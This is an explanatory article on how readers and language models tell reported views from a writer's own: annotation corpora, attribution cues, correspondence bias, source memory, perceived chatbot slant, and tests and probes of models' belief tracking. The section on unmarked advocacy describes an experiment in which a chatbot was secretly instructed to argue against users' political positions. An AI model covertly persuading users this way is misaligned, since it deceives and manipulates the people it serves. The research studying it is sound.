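Saurí tells annotators to treat all sources as equally reliable, so the writer gets the same uncommitted label for "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" and "China says it is able to contain bird flu". Ordinary readers do use what they know about sources. In *Veridicality and utterance understanding*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts had ten people judge each of 642 FactBank events. At least six readers agreed on 156 of the events for which FactBank labels the writer uncommitted. They judged 94 of these certain and only 21 uncommitted. However, they were judging whether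 the event happened, not whether the writer vouched for it.

The same team argues in *Did It Happen?* (2012) that readers who saw the sentence "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" in the *New York Times* would reliably conclude that he had resigned, because they trust both the newspaper and the company on this subject.

*The CommitmentBank*, by de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, records what readers think the speaker is committed to in 1,200 passages, which cover 48 verbs. In each passage, the verb is negated, qualified by a word like "might", or placed in a question or an "if" clause. At least eight people rated each passage from −3 (the speaker is certain that the clause after the verb is false) to +3 (the speaker is certain that it is true).

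The verb alone was a poor guide to the speaker's commitment. "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" suggests that she has one, but a speaker who says he doesn't know "that I'd trade my dog in for the world" means that he wouldn't. On average, raters judged speakers more certain of what followed "guess" or "tell" than of what followed "know". A program that relied on a list of factive verbs would therefore often misjudge the speaker's commitment.

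### Quotation marks and adverbs

Quotation marks around a whole sentence are a fairly good sign that the writer is only reporting. In the study of FactBank readers, de Marneffe and colleagues found that such marks reliably went with the uncommitted label. Scare quotes, which go around a word the writer uses but doesn't accept, are less informative. Degen and Tonhauser cite a sentence about how the media helped to establish falsely that "the 'villain' was refusing to negotiate". The writer evidently rejects the label "villain", but the marks don't show who applied it. The same marks can also enclose someone's exact words or an unfamiliar term, so a reader who sees "affordable" flats may not know whether the writer is quoting someone.

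Adverbs can show whether the writer accepts a reported claim. A writer endorses the claim in "Economists rightly say that caps shrink supply" and rejects it in "Henry, falsely, said that she failed calculus", one of Simons's examples. "Economists confidently say" describes only the economists. An adverb at the start of a sentence can be ambiguous. If a model writes "Unfortunately, economists say that caps shrink supply", "unfortunately" may apply to the shrinking, in which case the model has accepted the claim, or only to the fact that economists say so. "Reportedly" and "allegedly" attribute a claim to someone else without naming the source.

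### Headings, lists and interface devices

A heading can show whether the writer is reporting or endorsing the points below it. The same list item reads as a claim by opponents under "Arguments against rent caps", but as a drawback the writer accepts under "Drawbacks of rent caps". A heading such as "What landlords say" avoids repeating the attribution in every bullet, but a user who copies one bullet into an email loses the attribution. If a model adds its own verdict as the last bullet, readers will probably attribute that to the landlords too.

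A citation link, like the footnote to Ruiz's article, does not show whether the writer agrees with the source. If the link comes at the end of a paragraph, readers also have to guess how many of the sentences it supports.

A panel labeled "Statement from the tenants' union" shows who is speaking and where the statement ends, while a label like "Other perspectives" sets the text apart but doesn't identify the speaker. Panels and quotation marks need a spoken equivalent when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud.

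### Where a reported view stops

Attribution scope is hardest to judge when a report runs over several sentences. In this invented paragraph, only the first sentence names a holder:

1. "Critics argue that rent caps shrink the supply of homes."
2. "Landlords sell their flats or turn them into offices."
3. "In some cities, tenants wait years for a capped flat."
4. "Councils should therefore build more before they cap rents."

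Sentence 2 explains how the supply would shrink, so many readers will still attribute it to the critics. Sentence 3, about waiting times, could be the critics' next point or a fact the writer adds, and many readers will stop attributing the claims to the critics here. The advice in sentence 4 sounds like the writer's own. If it is, "therefore" also commits the writer to the earlier claims, because the advice depends on them.

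A reader who follows the rule that unmarked statements belong to the author would attribute only sentence 1 to the critics, while another reader could reasonably attribute the whole paragraph to them. The writer can prevent this ambiguity by starting sentence 2 with "They say that" and sentence 3 with "They add that". Sentence 4 could begin with "The critics conclude that" or "I agree with them that", depending on whose advice it is.

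FactBank's annotators face the same problem because they label one sentence at a time. When a quotation runs over several sentences, the middle ones may have no quotation marks. Under Saurí's guidelines, annotators give these sentences a placeholder source that stands for a speaker named elsewhere in the text.

Even within a sentence, it can be unclear where a reported view ends. Jo and colleagues discuss a statement that Jeb Bush "has promised four percent economic growth and 19 million new jobs", followed by the clause "if Bush is fortunate enough to serve two terms". The human annotators left the condition out of his promise. A language model included it, and Jo and colleagues thought the model's version might be better. Including the condition means that Bush promised the growth only if he served two terms, rather than outright.

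### Hidden and vague holders

In free indirect style, a writer presents someone's thoughts without a phrase like "she thought". A model might write, "The tenants have had enough. Why should they pay for a landlord's second yacht?" The question probably expresses the tenants' view, but the wording doesn't mark it as theirs, so it could also be the model's own.

Even "know" can be used from another person's perspective. Degen and Tonhauser discuss a sentence that begins "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" and goes on to say that two doctors later proved otherwise. Márta Abrusán, a linguist they cite, compares such sentences to free indirect discourse. The writer uses "knew" because people at the time felt sure, and the reader learns only from the rest of the sentence that they were wrong.

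Attributions to unnamed people are easier to notice but hard to check. Saurí's guidelines treat "Iraq is believed to have the ability to deliver chemical weapons" as reporting the belief of an unnamed group, probably experts. Under the same guidelines, "seemed" expresses the writer's own view unless the writer adds a phrase such as "to some analysts". So "Caps are believed to shrink supply" is a report, while "Caps seem to shrink supply" is the writer's own cautious claim.

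"Some say" is true of almost any opinion, since someone probably holds it. The reader can't tell who these people are, how many there are, or whether they know the subject. A writer can also use the phrase to disguise an endorsement or to introduce a weak version of a view they are about to attack. A writer who has a particular holder in mind can solve the problem by naming them. Otherwise, the writer can present the claim as their own or as a possibility that nobody in particular has defended.

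### Repairing unclear cues

The rewrites in this table assume that the writer knows who holds the view.

| Cue | What it signals | How it fails | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think caps fail." | The speaker holds the view | It may express doubt instead | "My view, which I hold firmly, is that caps fail." |
| "According to the unions, caps help, and the city should adopt one." | The unions hold the view | Its reach is unclear | "The unions say that caps help. They want the city to adopt one." |
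| "Experts say caps shrink supply." | Experts hold the view | As an answer, it can pass for a yes | "Experts say caps shrink supply. I have no view on whether they are right." |
| "The mayor admits that caps fail." | The mayor concedes a truth | It endorses the claim in passing | "The mayor says that caps fail." |
| "Affordable" in scare quotes | The writer rejects the word | Nobody is named as using it | "Flats that the developer calls 'affordable'" |
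| "Unfortunately, economists say caps fail." | The writer regrets something | What the writer regrets is unclear | "Economists say caps fail. If they are right, that is unfortunate." |
| The heading "Drawbacks of caps" | The writer accepts every item | The items may be only one side's claims | "Drawbacks that landlords see in caps" |
| "Caps fail", with a link to Ruiz | The claim has a source | An opinion looks like a fact | "Ruiz argues that caps fail", with the same link |
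| "Critics argue", followed by unmarked sentences | Critics hold the first claim | The end of the report is unclear | "They add that landlords sell their flats." |
| "Some say caps fail." | Someone else holds the view | Readers can't check who | "The landlords' association says that caps fail." |

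## When do people take a reported view for the speaker's own?

Readers can take a reported view for the writer's own even when the writer names who holds it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people attribute opinions to speakers who were told to argue for them. People also often remember a claim but forget where it came from. Most of this evidence concerns human speakers. In experiments on chatbots, researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as whether an answer seems politically slanted or changes people's minds.

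Suppose a model's answer includes the sentence "Landlords say that rent caps shrink supply." One reader concludes that the model opposes caps. Another concludes that caps do shrink supply, without forming any idea of what the model thinks. A third understands the sentence correctly but, a month later, remembers the claim and forgets that it came from landlords.

People can make one of these errors without the other. Someone who thinks the model opposes caps may trust the claim less for that reason. It can also be reasonable to take a reported claim as fact if the person who holds it is reliable, but landlords have an obvious interest in the debate about caps.

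### Arguing a side on instruction

Jones and Harris (1967) reported the classic experiments in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave 51 psychology students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they presented as another student's exam answer. The exam question required the essayist to defend Castro's Cuba, required him to criticise it, or let him choose. The students then estimated the essayist's true attitude by predicting his answers to ten questions. Scores could range from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro).

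A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as a draft for a college debate in which the team's adviser had either assigned the side or left it open. The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment and instruction | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, free choice | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, assigned side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, free choice | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
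| Debate, assigned side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Students inferred the essayist's views from the side the essay took, even when they knew the essayist had no choice of side. The side affected these students' judgments about half as much as it affected those of students who thought the essayist had chosen it. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that people's attitudes match their behaviour even when the situation explains the behaviour.

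In the debate experiment, students who read an assigned pro-Castro essay rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Jones and Harris also had some students write an assigned essay themselves before they read the debater's. This should have reminded them how little such an essay reveals about its writer, but it made no systematic difference to their average estimates of the debater's own view.

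Individual students' judgments varied widely around the averages. When the writer had been told to defend Castro, some students relied on what the essay said and others discounted it almost entirely. Students in doubt may have fallen back on their own opinions. In the debate experiment, seven students read such an essay without first writing one, and their estimates of the debater's attitude correlated at 0.93 with their own attitudes. But seven people are too few to show much, and the correlation disappeared among those who had written an essay first.

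Students also noticed when a debater argued the assigned side half-heartedly. Debaters who wrote a balanced speech received an average estimate of about 40 if they had been told to criticise Castro, and 33 if they had been told to defend him. If readers treat chatbots the same way, a model that fills a requested campaign speech with caveats may seem to oppose the campaign.

In a third experiment, students heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation. On the recording, an experimenter gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, so listeners had less reason to think he had come up with them himself. The side he argued still strongly affected what they thought he believed. They also inferred his views on subjects he hadn't mentioned, such as the rights of trade unions.

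The students may not have been irrational. Jones and Harris point out that a debater who hated his side could have refused it or left the team, and that a speech may show how familiar the speaker is with the arguments. An observer who thinks advisers give people sides they can argue well would be right to infer something about the speaker's views from an assigned speech, though the experiments don't establish how much.

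Carleton College's course page *Possible Explanations* says that researchers have replicated the effect for over 30 years, mostly with American college students. It lists several possible influences on the size of the effect, including how the experimenter limits the essayist's choice, what participants think the study is for, and the mental effort people need to revise their first impression of someone's character.

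Applying this to chatbots is an extrapolation. It fits performed views best, since a debate speech written on request is the same kind of text. The user who requested the speech knows who chose the side, but a colleague who receives it by email may not. A skillful speech is also weaker evidence of conviction when a model writes it, because a model can usually write a competent speech for either side. A reader who judges the model like a human debater would therefore read too much into a good speech. The bias could be smaller for reported views, because "Landlords say" names the holder within the sentence, whereas Jones and Harris's students had to combine the essay with separate information about how it came to be written.

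### Traits that transfer to the speaker

People can also gain a reputation from what they say about others. Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton (2018), in *Spontaneous trait inference and transference*, give the example of Mary, who says that her friend John returned a wallet with all the money in it. Listeners associate honesty with both John and Mary. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference, and Skowronski and colleagues demonstrated it in 1998.

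Listeners don't seem to use reasoning when they take a reported view for the speaker's own. In an experiment by Brown and Bassili that Ramos and colleagues describe, even a picture of a banana became associated with a trait when it appeared next to a description of someone's behaviour. *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference* reports that asking participants to consider whether a statement was true or a lie weakened the traits they inferred about people who described themselves, but not the traits they associated with people who described someone else.

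Most of these studies showed participants a photograph of the speaker, but Ramos and colleagues used only names. They showed 52 students sentences such as "Paul Campbell said that his friend Isaac can speak three different languages", which implies that Isaac is intelligent. Later the students saw each name with a trait and had to say whether that word had been in the sentence. When the sentence described the named person's own behaviour, students wrongly recognised the trait it implied 52% of the time, compared with 35% for a trait from another sentence. When the named person had only described a friend, they wrongly recognised the implied trait 37% of the time and a trait from another sentence 45% of the time. That difference was not significant, so the study found no evidence that the friend's trait transferred to the speaker when students saw only a name.

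This result suggests that little transfer would occur with a text chatbot, which has no face, and that more might occur with an animated assistant that speaks. Neither prediction comes from a test on chatbots. Traits also differ from opinions. A model that describes a landlord's ruthless behaviour might seem ruthless itself, but that wouldn't make readers think it shares the landlord's view of rent caps. Trait transference therefore supports the worry about reported views less directly than correspondence bias does.

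### Remembering the claim but not the holder

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, explain that psychologists distinguish item memory, which is remembering that you have come across something before, from source memory, which is remembering where, when and how. According to the leading theory, people work out the source from details such as the setting or how the information looked, rather than from a stored label. If the details from two sources are too similar, people rely on cues such as how familiar the information feels, and make more mistakes.

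A chatbot's answer may provide few details that help readers remember whose view was whose, because it presents the landlords' views, the tenants' unions' views and its own advice in the same typeface and the same fluent prose. Someone who heard a landlord and a union organiser speak at a meeting could connect each view with a different face and voice.

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember what an AI contributed to their work. The researchers asked 184 participants for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember which ideas and sentences had involved the AI. They did best when they had done both steps alone. Compared with that, the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea had come from the AI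 and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the AI helped with the sentence.

If someone were right nine times in ten, a 95% fall in the odds of being right would leave them right about three times in ten, so their accuracy would fall by about two-thirds. Participants also overrated their memory, so they couldn't have relied on their confidence to know when to check.

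This shows that source memory can fail for content made with AI, but the participants only had to tell their own work from the AI's. The study did not test whether people who read a chatbot's answer later confuse landlords' views with economists', or either group's views with the chatbot's.

Forgetting who holds a view matters most when the holder was a reason to doubt it. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time as people stop connecting it with the source. The effect is hard to produce, and appears most reliably when people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after taking in the message. An answer would come close to those conditions if it gave a page of landlords' arguments and attributed them only at the end. This is a reason to name the holder first, though the research studied other kinds of messages.

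### What readers make of a chatbot's opinions

The largest study of how people perceive political views in chatbot answers is by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, and participants judged the political slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The 10,007 American participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

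For 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Participants judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least.

Some of the answers did take sides. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The sentence doesn't attribute this view to anyone else, so a reader who took it as the model's position would not have misread it. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often people mistake a reported view for an endorsed one.

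The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. Participants found these answers less biased and better, and said they were more likely to trust them. The drop in perceived slant was particularly clear among Republicans. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer now included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that the states remained divided. Words such as "balance" and "complex" also appeared more often in the neutral answers.

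The instruction changed the arguments, the vocabulary and the verdict together, so these results don't show what clearer attribution would do by itself. Attribution might not be enough, because an answer that opened every sentence with "opponents of the death penalty say" would still seem slanted if it never mentioned the supporters. Participants also rated the text, and a person can find a text left-leaning without thinking that the model has political beliefs.

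Readers who credit a chatbot with an opinion may treat everything else it tells them differently. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people interact with AI assistants prompted to take on particular opinions and personalities. Participants found assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. These assistants had been set up to have opinions, so the participants made no error, but a tenant who wrongly thinks that a model opposes rent caps might discount its accurate summary of the tenancy laws for the same reason. News organisations run a similar risk when a chatbot credits them with opinions they only reported.

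A disclaimer might prevent such errors, but experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which researchers labelled messages about public policy as the work of an AI or of a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but it made no difference to how much the messages persuaded them.

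Other experiments did find an effect, but on a different outcome. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people who thought a message came from an AI were more open to the opposing side, were more willing to share counterarguments, and felt less animosity towards those who disagreed. This doesn't contradict the survey experiment, because being willing to hear an argument is different from accepting it.

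In both cases, readers learned from the label who wrote the message, but not whose view it was. "Written by AI" could appear above a model's own advice, a summary of what landlords think, or a speech that a campaign requested. A label such as "The user asked for arguments on one side" might work differently, because it explains why the text is one-sided. Jones and Harris's results suggest that it would make readers less inclined to credit the writer with the view, but wouldn't remove that tendency.

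### Does unmarked advocacy change people's minds?

A company could instruct its chatbot to favour a policy without telling users. This might be especially persuasive if readers take unmarked claims as facts, because they may not notice that the chatbot is arguing for a side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of this concern with 3,160 registered voters in three US states.

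For about four weeks, participants used a chatbot that the researchers had built. The researchers then divided them into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing position on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot was supposed to mention basic income as "one live policy idea" and add a sentence or two arguing for or against it. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

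The researchers asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. The hidden instruction moved the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden instruction and 0.36 for the open conversation.

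Much of the difference arose because the hidden arguments rarely appeared. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. Among those who received an argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

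Velez and colleagues varied whether the chatbot argued covertly or openly, and the two versions also differed in length and focus. They did not vary attribution, so they did not compare "Basic income gives workers security" with "Supporters say that basic income gives workers security" or "I think basic income gives workers security". The small effect therefore doesn't show that unmarked claims are harmless, and the large effect doesn't show that marking a view makes it more persuasive.

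An earlier test on the same platform gives more reason for concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either favourable or balanced on the subject. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rents is in a similar position, because they have already chosen the subject and will read a whole answer about it.

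The open conversation also suggests that attribution has limits. Participants were much more likely than those who had an ordinary chat to think that this chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds. People can evidently recognise that a speaker is arguing for a side and still be convinced. Likewise, a reader who knows that a claim comes from landlords may still accept it.

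To isolate the effect of attribution, an experiment would have to present the same arguments as the model's view, as the landlords' view, or with no cue about whose view they are. Researchers could ask participants right away whether the model agrees with the arguments and whether the claims are true, then ask a few weeks later whose arguments they were.

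## Can models keep track of who believes what?

A language model has to track who holds a view before it can attribute the view to them. Recent models usually do this correctly in short tests, even when the belief is false. They make more mistakes when a question about a belief looks like a request to check a fact, and older models often misjudged the views of people who repeated a claim in order to reject it. Researchers have found that some models process what a character believes separately from what is true, although the measurements behind this finding can pick up the wrong person's opinion.

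### False beliefs

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even though the claim is a myth. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test that includes questions like this. The 15 models tested answered correctly 80.7% of the time when a third person held the false belief, but only 54.4% of the time when the user did.

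The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in 2025 and reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the rate fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones.

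A follow-up suggests that the models were often evaluating the claim itself rather than the speaker's belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten newer open-weight models the same 1,000 statements with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal makes sense if the models were evaluating the claim, because doubt is appropriate when a claim is false.

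The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of reasoning texts, about 43% checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those texts led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Requiring them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore often recognise the user's belief, but they tended to judge the claim instead.

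KaBLE's multiple-choice format makes this tendency look worse than it might be in conversation. A good answer to the knuckles question would be "Yes, you said so, but it's a myth". The only options are yes, no and undeterminable, so a model can't add the correction. Nguyen and Salim also did not test the leading closed models.

To test whether someone can track other people's beliefs, psychologists usually tell a story in which an object moves while a character is away, then ask where the character will look for it. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models answered with probabilities. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was. Human adults did slightly worse, because knowing the object's real location raised the probability they gave that location by 11 points. The older GPT-4o gave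 the correct place only 43% when the story did not reveal where the object had gone, and about 77% when it did.

A model can answer a question about a story correctly and still be wrong about which characters know what. *OmniToM* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, list and classify the beliefs of the characters in a story. The models were right only 56% to 75% of the time about which characters had access to a piece of information. Some answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened in their absence. A model that summarises a long dispute has to keep track of what many people know at once, so a correct answer to a single question is weak evidence that it can.

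### Repeating a claim to reject it

People who argue against a claim often have to repeat it. Someone who writes "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions a hateful claim without making it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could recognise this difference. They used 1,826 pairs, each made up of a hateful or misinformative statement and a reply that countered it. On average, the longest run of words a reply shared with its statement was 3.4 words, and replies on social media often lack quotation marks to show that the words are someone else's.

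In the first task, three OpenAI models had to say whether a text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake with only 7% and 8% of them, but it also classified half of the actual misinformation as mention.

The second task was to detect hate speech and misinformation, as a content moderator would. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses in the first task, but only 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. Confusing use with mention may therefore lead models to censor the people who correct false claims. Some replies may also be harder to understand, which would cause errors in both tasks.

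When Gligorić and colleagues added an explanation of the use-mention distinction to the prompt, the models made significantly fewer errors. As with KaBLE, an instruction brought out an ability that the models did not reliably apply on their own. These models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Saying what one does not believe

Moore's paradox can be used to test whether a model recognizes what a speaker vouches for. It involves sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which can be true but sound absurd as assertions. *Assertion and Belief* gave such sentences, spoken by an imaginary character called Robin, to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families. Like people, the models generally found them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than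 outright contradictions.

The absurdity disappears if Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Models that reasoned before answering accepted the sentence 53 points more often in that setting than when she asserted it, while the change for an ordinary sentence was only 6 points. So the models responded to the difference between asserting words and reading them aloud.

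The researchers then tested whether the models worked this out from what Robin could sensibly say. They collected the models' suggestions for why she might have said each sentence and sorted them into twelve situations. These differed in whether the gate was closed, what evidence Robin had, what she believed, and whether she was asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. They also defined four candidate speakers, each with a different rule for what Robin may say. The table shows which rules allow the paradoxical sentence in three of the situations.

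| Robin's situation | Anything true | Anything true, but reading aloud is exempt | Only what her evidence supports, with the same exemption | Only what she believes, with the same exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence or opinion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She has seen that it is closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| She reads out that it is closed, but knows it is open | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

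Each candidate speaker also prefers informative sentences, so a sentence that the rule allows gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of situations in which it is literally true. If we add to the three situations in the table a fourth in which Robin knows the gate is closed, "The gate is closed" is true in three situations and the paradoxical sentence is true in two. When Robin reads aloud, she may say either sentence. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first with probability 40% and the second with probability 60%.

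The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. The answers from Qwen, Gemma and Claude fitted the belief rule best. For example, if Robin had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe but couldn't bring herself to believe it, these models rated her as likely to say it was not safe. The K2 models' answers fitted the evidence rule equally well when the models reasoned first.

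But when the researchers asked what situation Robin must be in if she says the paradoxical sentence, the models often chose one in which they had earlier judged that she would not say it. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27% and 58% of such situations, depending on the model family. Their reasoning texts suggest that they may have relied on a remembered rule, though such texts aren't a dependable record of how a model reaches its answer. When the sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the texts by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that asserting implies believing. In none of the texts did they work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. A remembered rule about a famous puzzle would help little with ordinary reports, where the speaker's commitment is rarely so obvious.

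### When a belief in the prompt changes the answer

A model can correctly identify whose belief it is reading and still adopt it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how often models adopt false claims such as "The capital of France is London." They worded the claims in 19 ways, making about 66,000 statements, and tested 18 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. After a statement of the London claim, they asked the model whether London was the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris, and they left out facts that it couldn't answer correctly beforehand.

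Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", emotional appeals and appeals to authority ("According to Wikipedia") were among the most persuasive to models. Weak claims ("might be London") and reports of someone's belief ("My professor believes") were among the least persuasive. So attributing a claim to an authority made models more likely to adopt it, while attributing it to a person's belief made them less likely to.

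Models trained to follow instructions were mostly harder to persuade than versions trained only to predict text. Larger Llama and Gemma models were also harder to persuade than smaller ones, but Qwen models of every size often adopted the claims. The study did not ask the models who held the belief, so it cannot distinguish two errors that would need different remedies. A model that answers "London" after an appeal to Wikipedia may have kept track of the source but given it too much weight, or it may have lost track of the source.

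### Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Answers alone can't distinguish those two errors, so some researchers examine what happens inside the model. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property of a text from the model's internal activity. To build one that distinguishes true answers from false ones, researchers take these steps:

1. They collect questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and pair each with both "Yes" and "No".
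2. They run each pair through the model and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers computes while processing the answer.
3. They give each of these numbers a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted sum is high for true answers and low for false ones. In symbols, the probe's output is *p* = σ(θ·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the list of activations, θ the weights and *b* a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
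4. They test the probe on questions that they held back.

Researchers can build a probe for someone's belief in the same way. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues used stories that a character understands only in part, while an "oracle" sees everything. They trained separate probes for the two perspectives on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Both probes worked, though the oracle's belief was generally easier to read than the character's. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to models that process video, and again found many places in the network where a probe could read the character's belief.

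The "self" in Zhu and colleagues' title refers to the oracle, whose beliefs match the facts of the story. The oracle is a reasonable stand-in for the model's own view of a story, but there are no such facts for a question like whether a city should cap rents. Also, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can test which of a model's activations affect its answer by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the model's activity from one text into another. One part carried the colour, and it worked much the same way whether the question was about Anna's belief or the real cup. A second part, active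 at the end of the question, determined which of the two colours the model gave. Copying this second part always switched the answer between the real colour and the believed one, and never brought in a colour from the other text.

The model also depends on this second part in normal use. When the researchers removed the part for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%. When a sentence mentioned neither belief nor reality, such as "The cup is", the models usually completed it with the real colour.

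If models handle longer texts in this way, a model might keep the content of the landlords' claim but lose track that it is only their belief. This is a conjecture, because Steele and colleagues did these experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using short templates that include an explicit statement of what is real. A text about a rent dispute usually contains only competing claims.

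### Probes that find someone else's opinion

A probe needs examples with known answers, which researchers may not have for the questions that matter most. Burns and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose outputs behave like the probabilities of a statement and its opposite. If *p*⁺ is the output for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and *p*⁻ the output for "Are cats mammals? No", the method tries to minimise

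(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probes that give both answers a probability near one half.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this condition fits any yes-or-no property equally well. Suppose the question is whether a film review is positive, and the text says a character named Alice thinks it is. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0, so both terms are zero. If Alice thinks the review is negative, the values swap and both terms are still zero. The method therefore can't distinguish Alice's opinion from the truth.

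Researchers randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but did no better than chance at predicting whether the reviews themselves were positive or negative. In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, and these probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

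This doesn't establish that the model represents Alice's opinion as hers. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each text with either "Banana" or "Shed", many probes learned to detect which word was there instead, so the method seems to find whatever stands out most. They also note that in the film experiment the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches an earlier one. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, but those labels record what people take to be true, which may differ from what the model would endorse.

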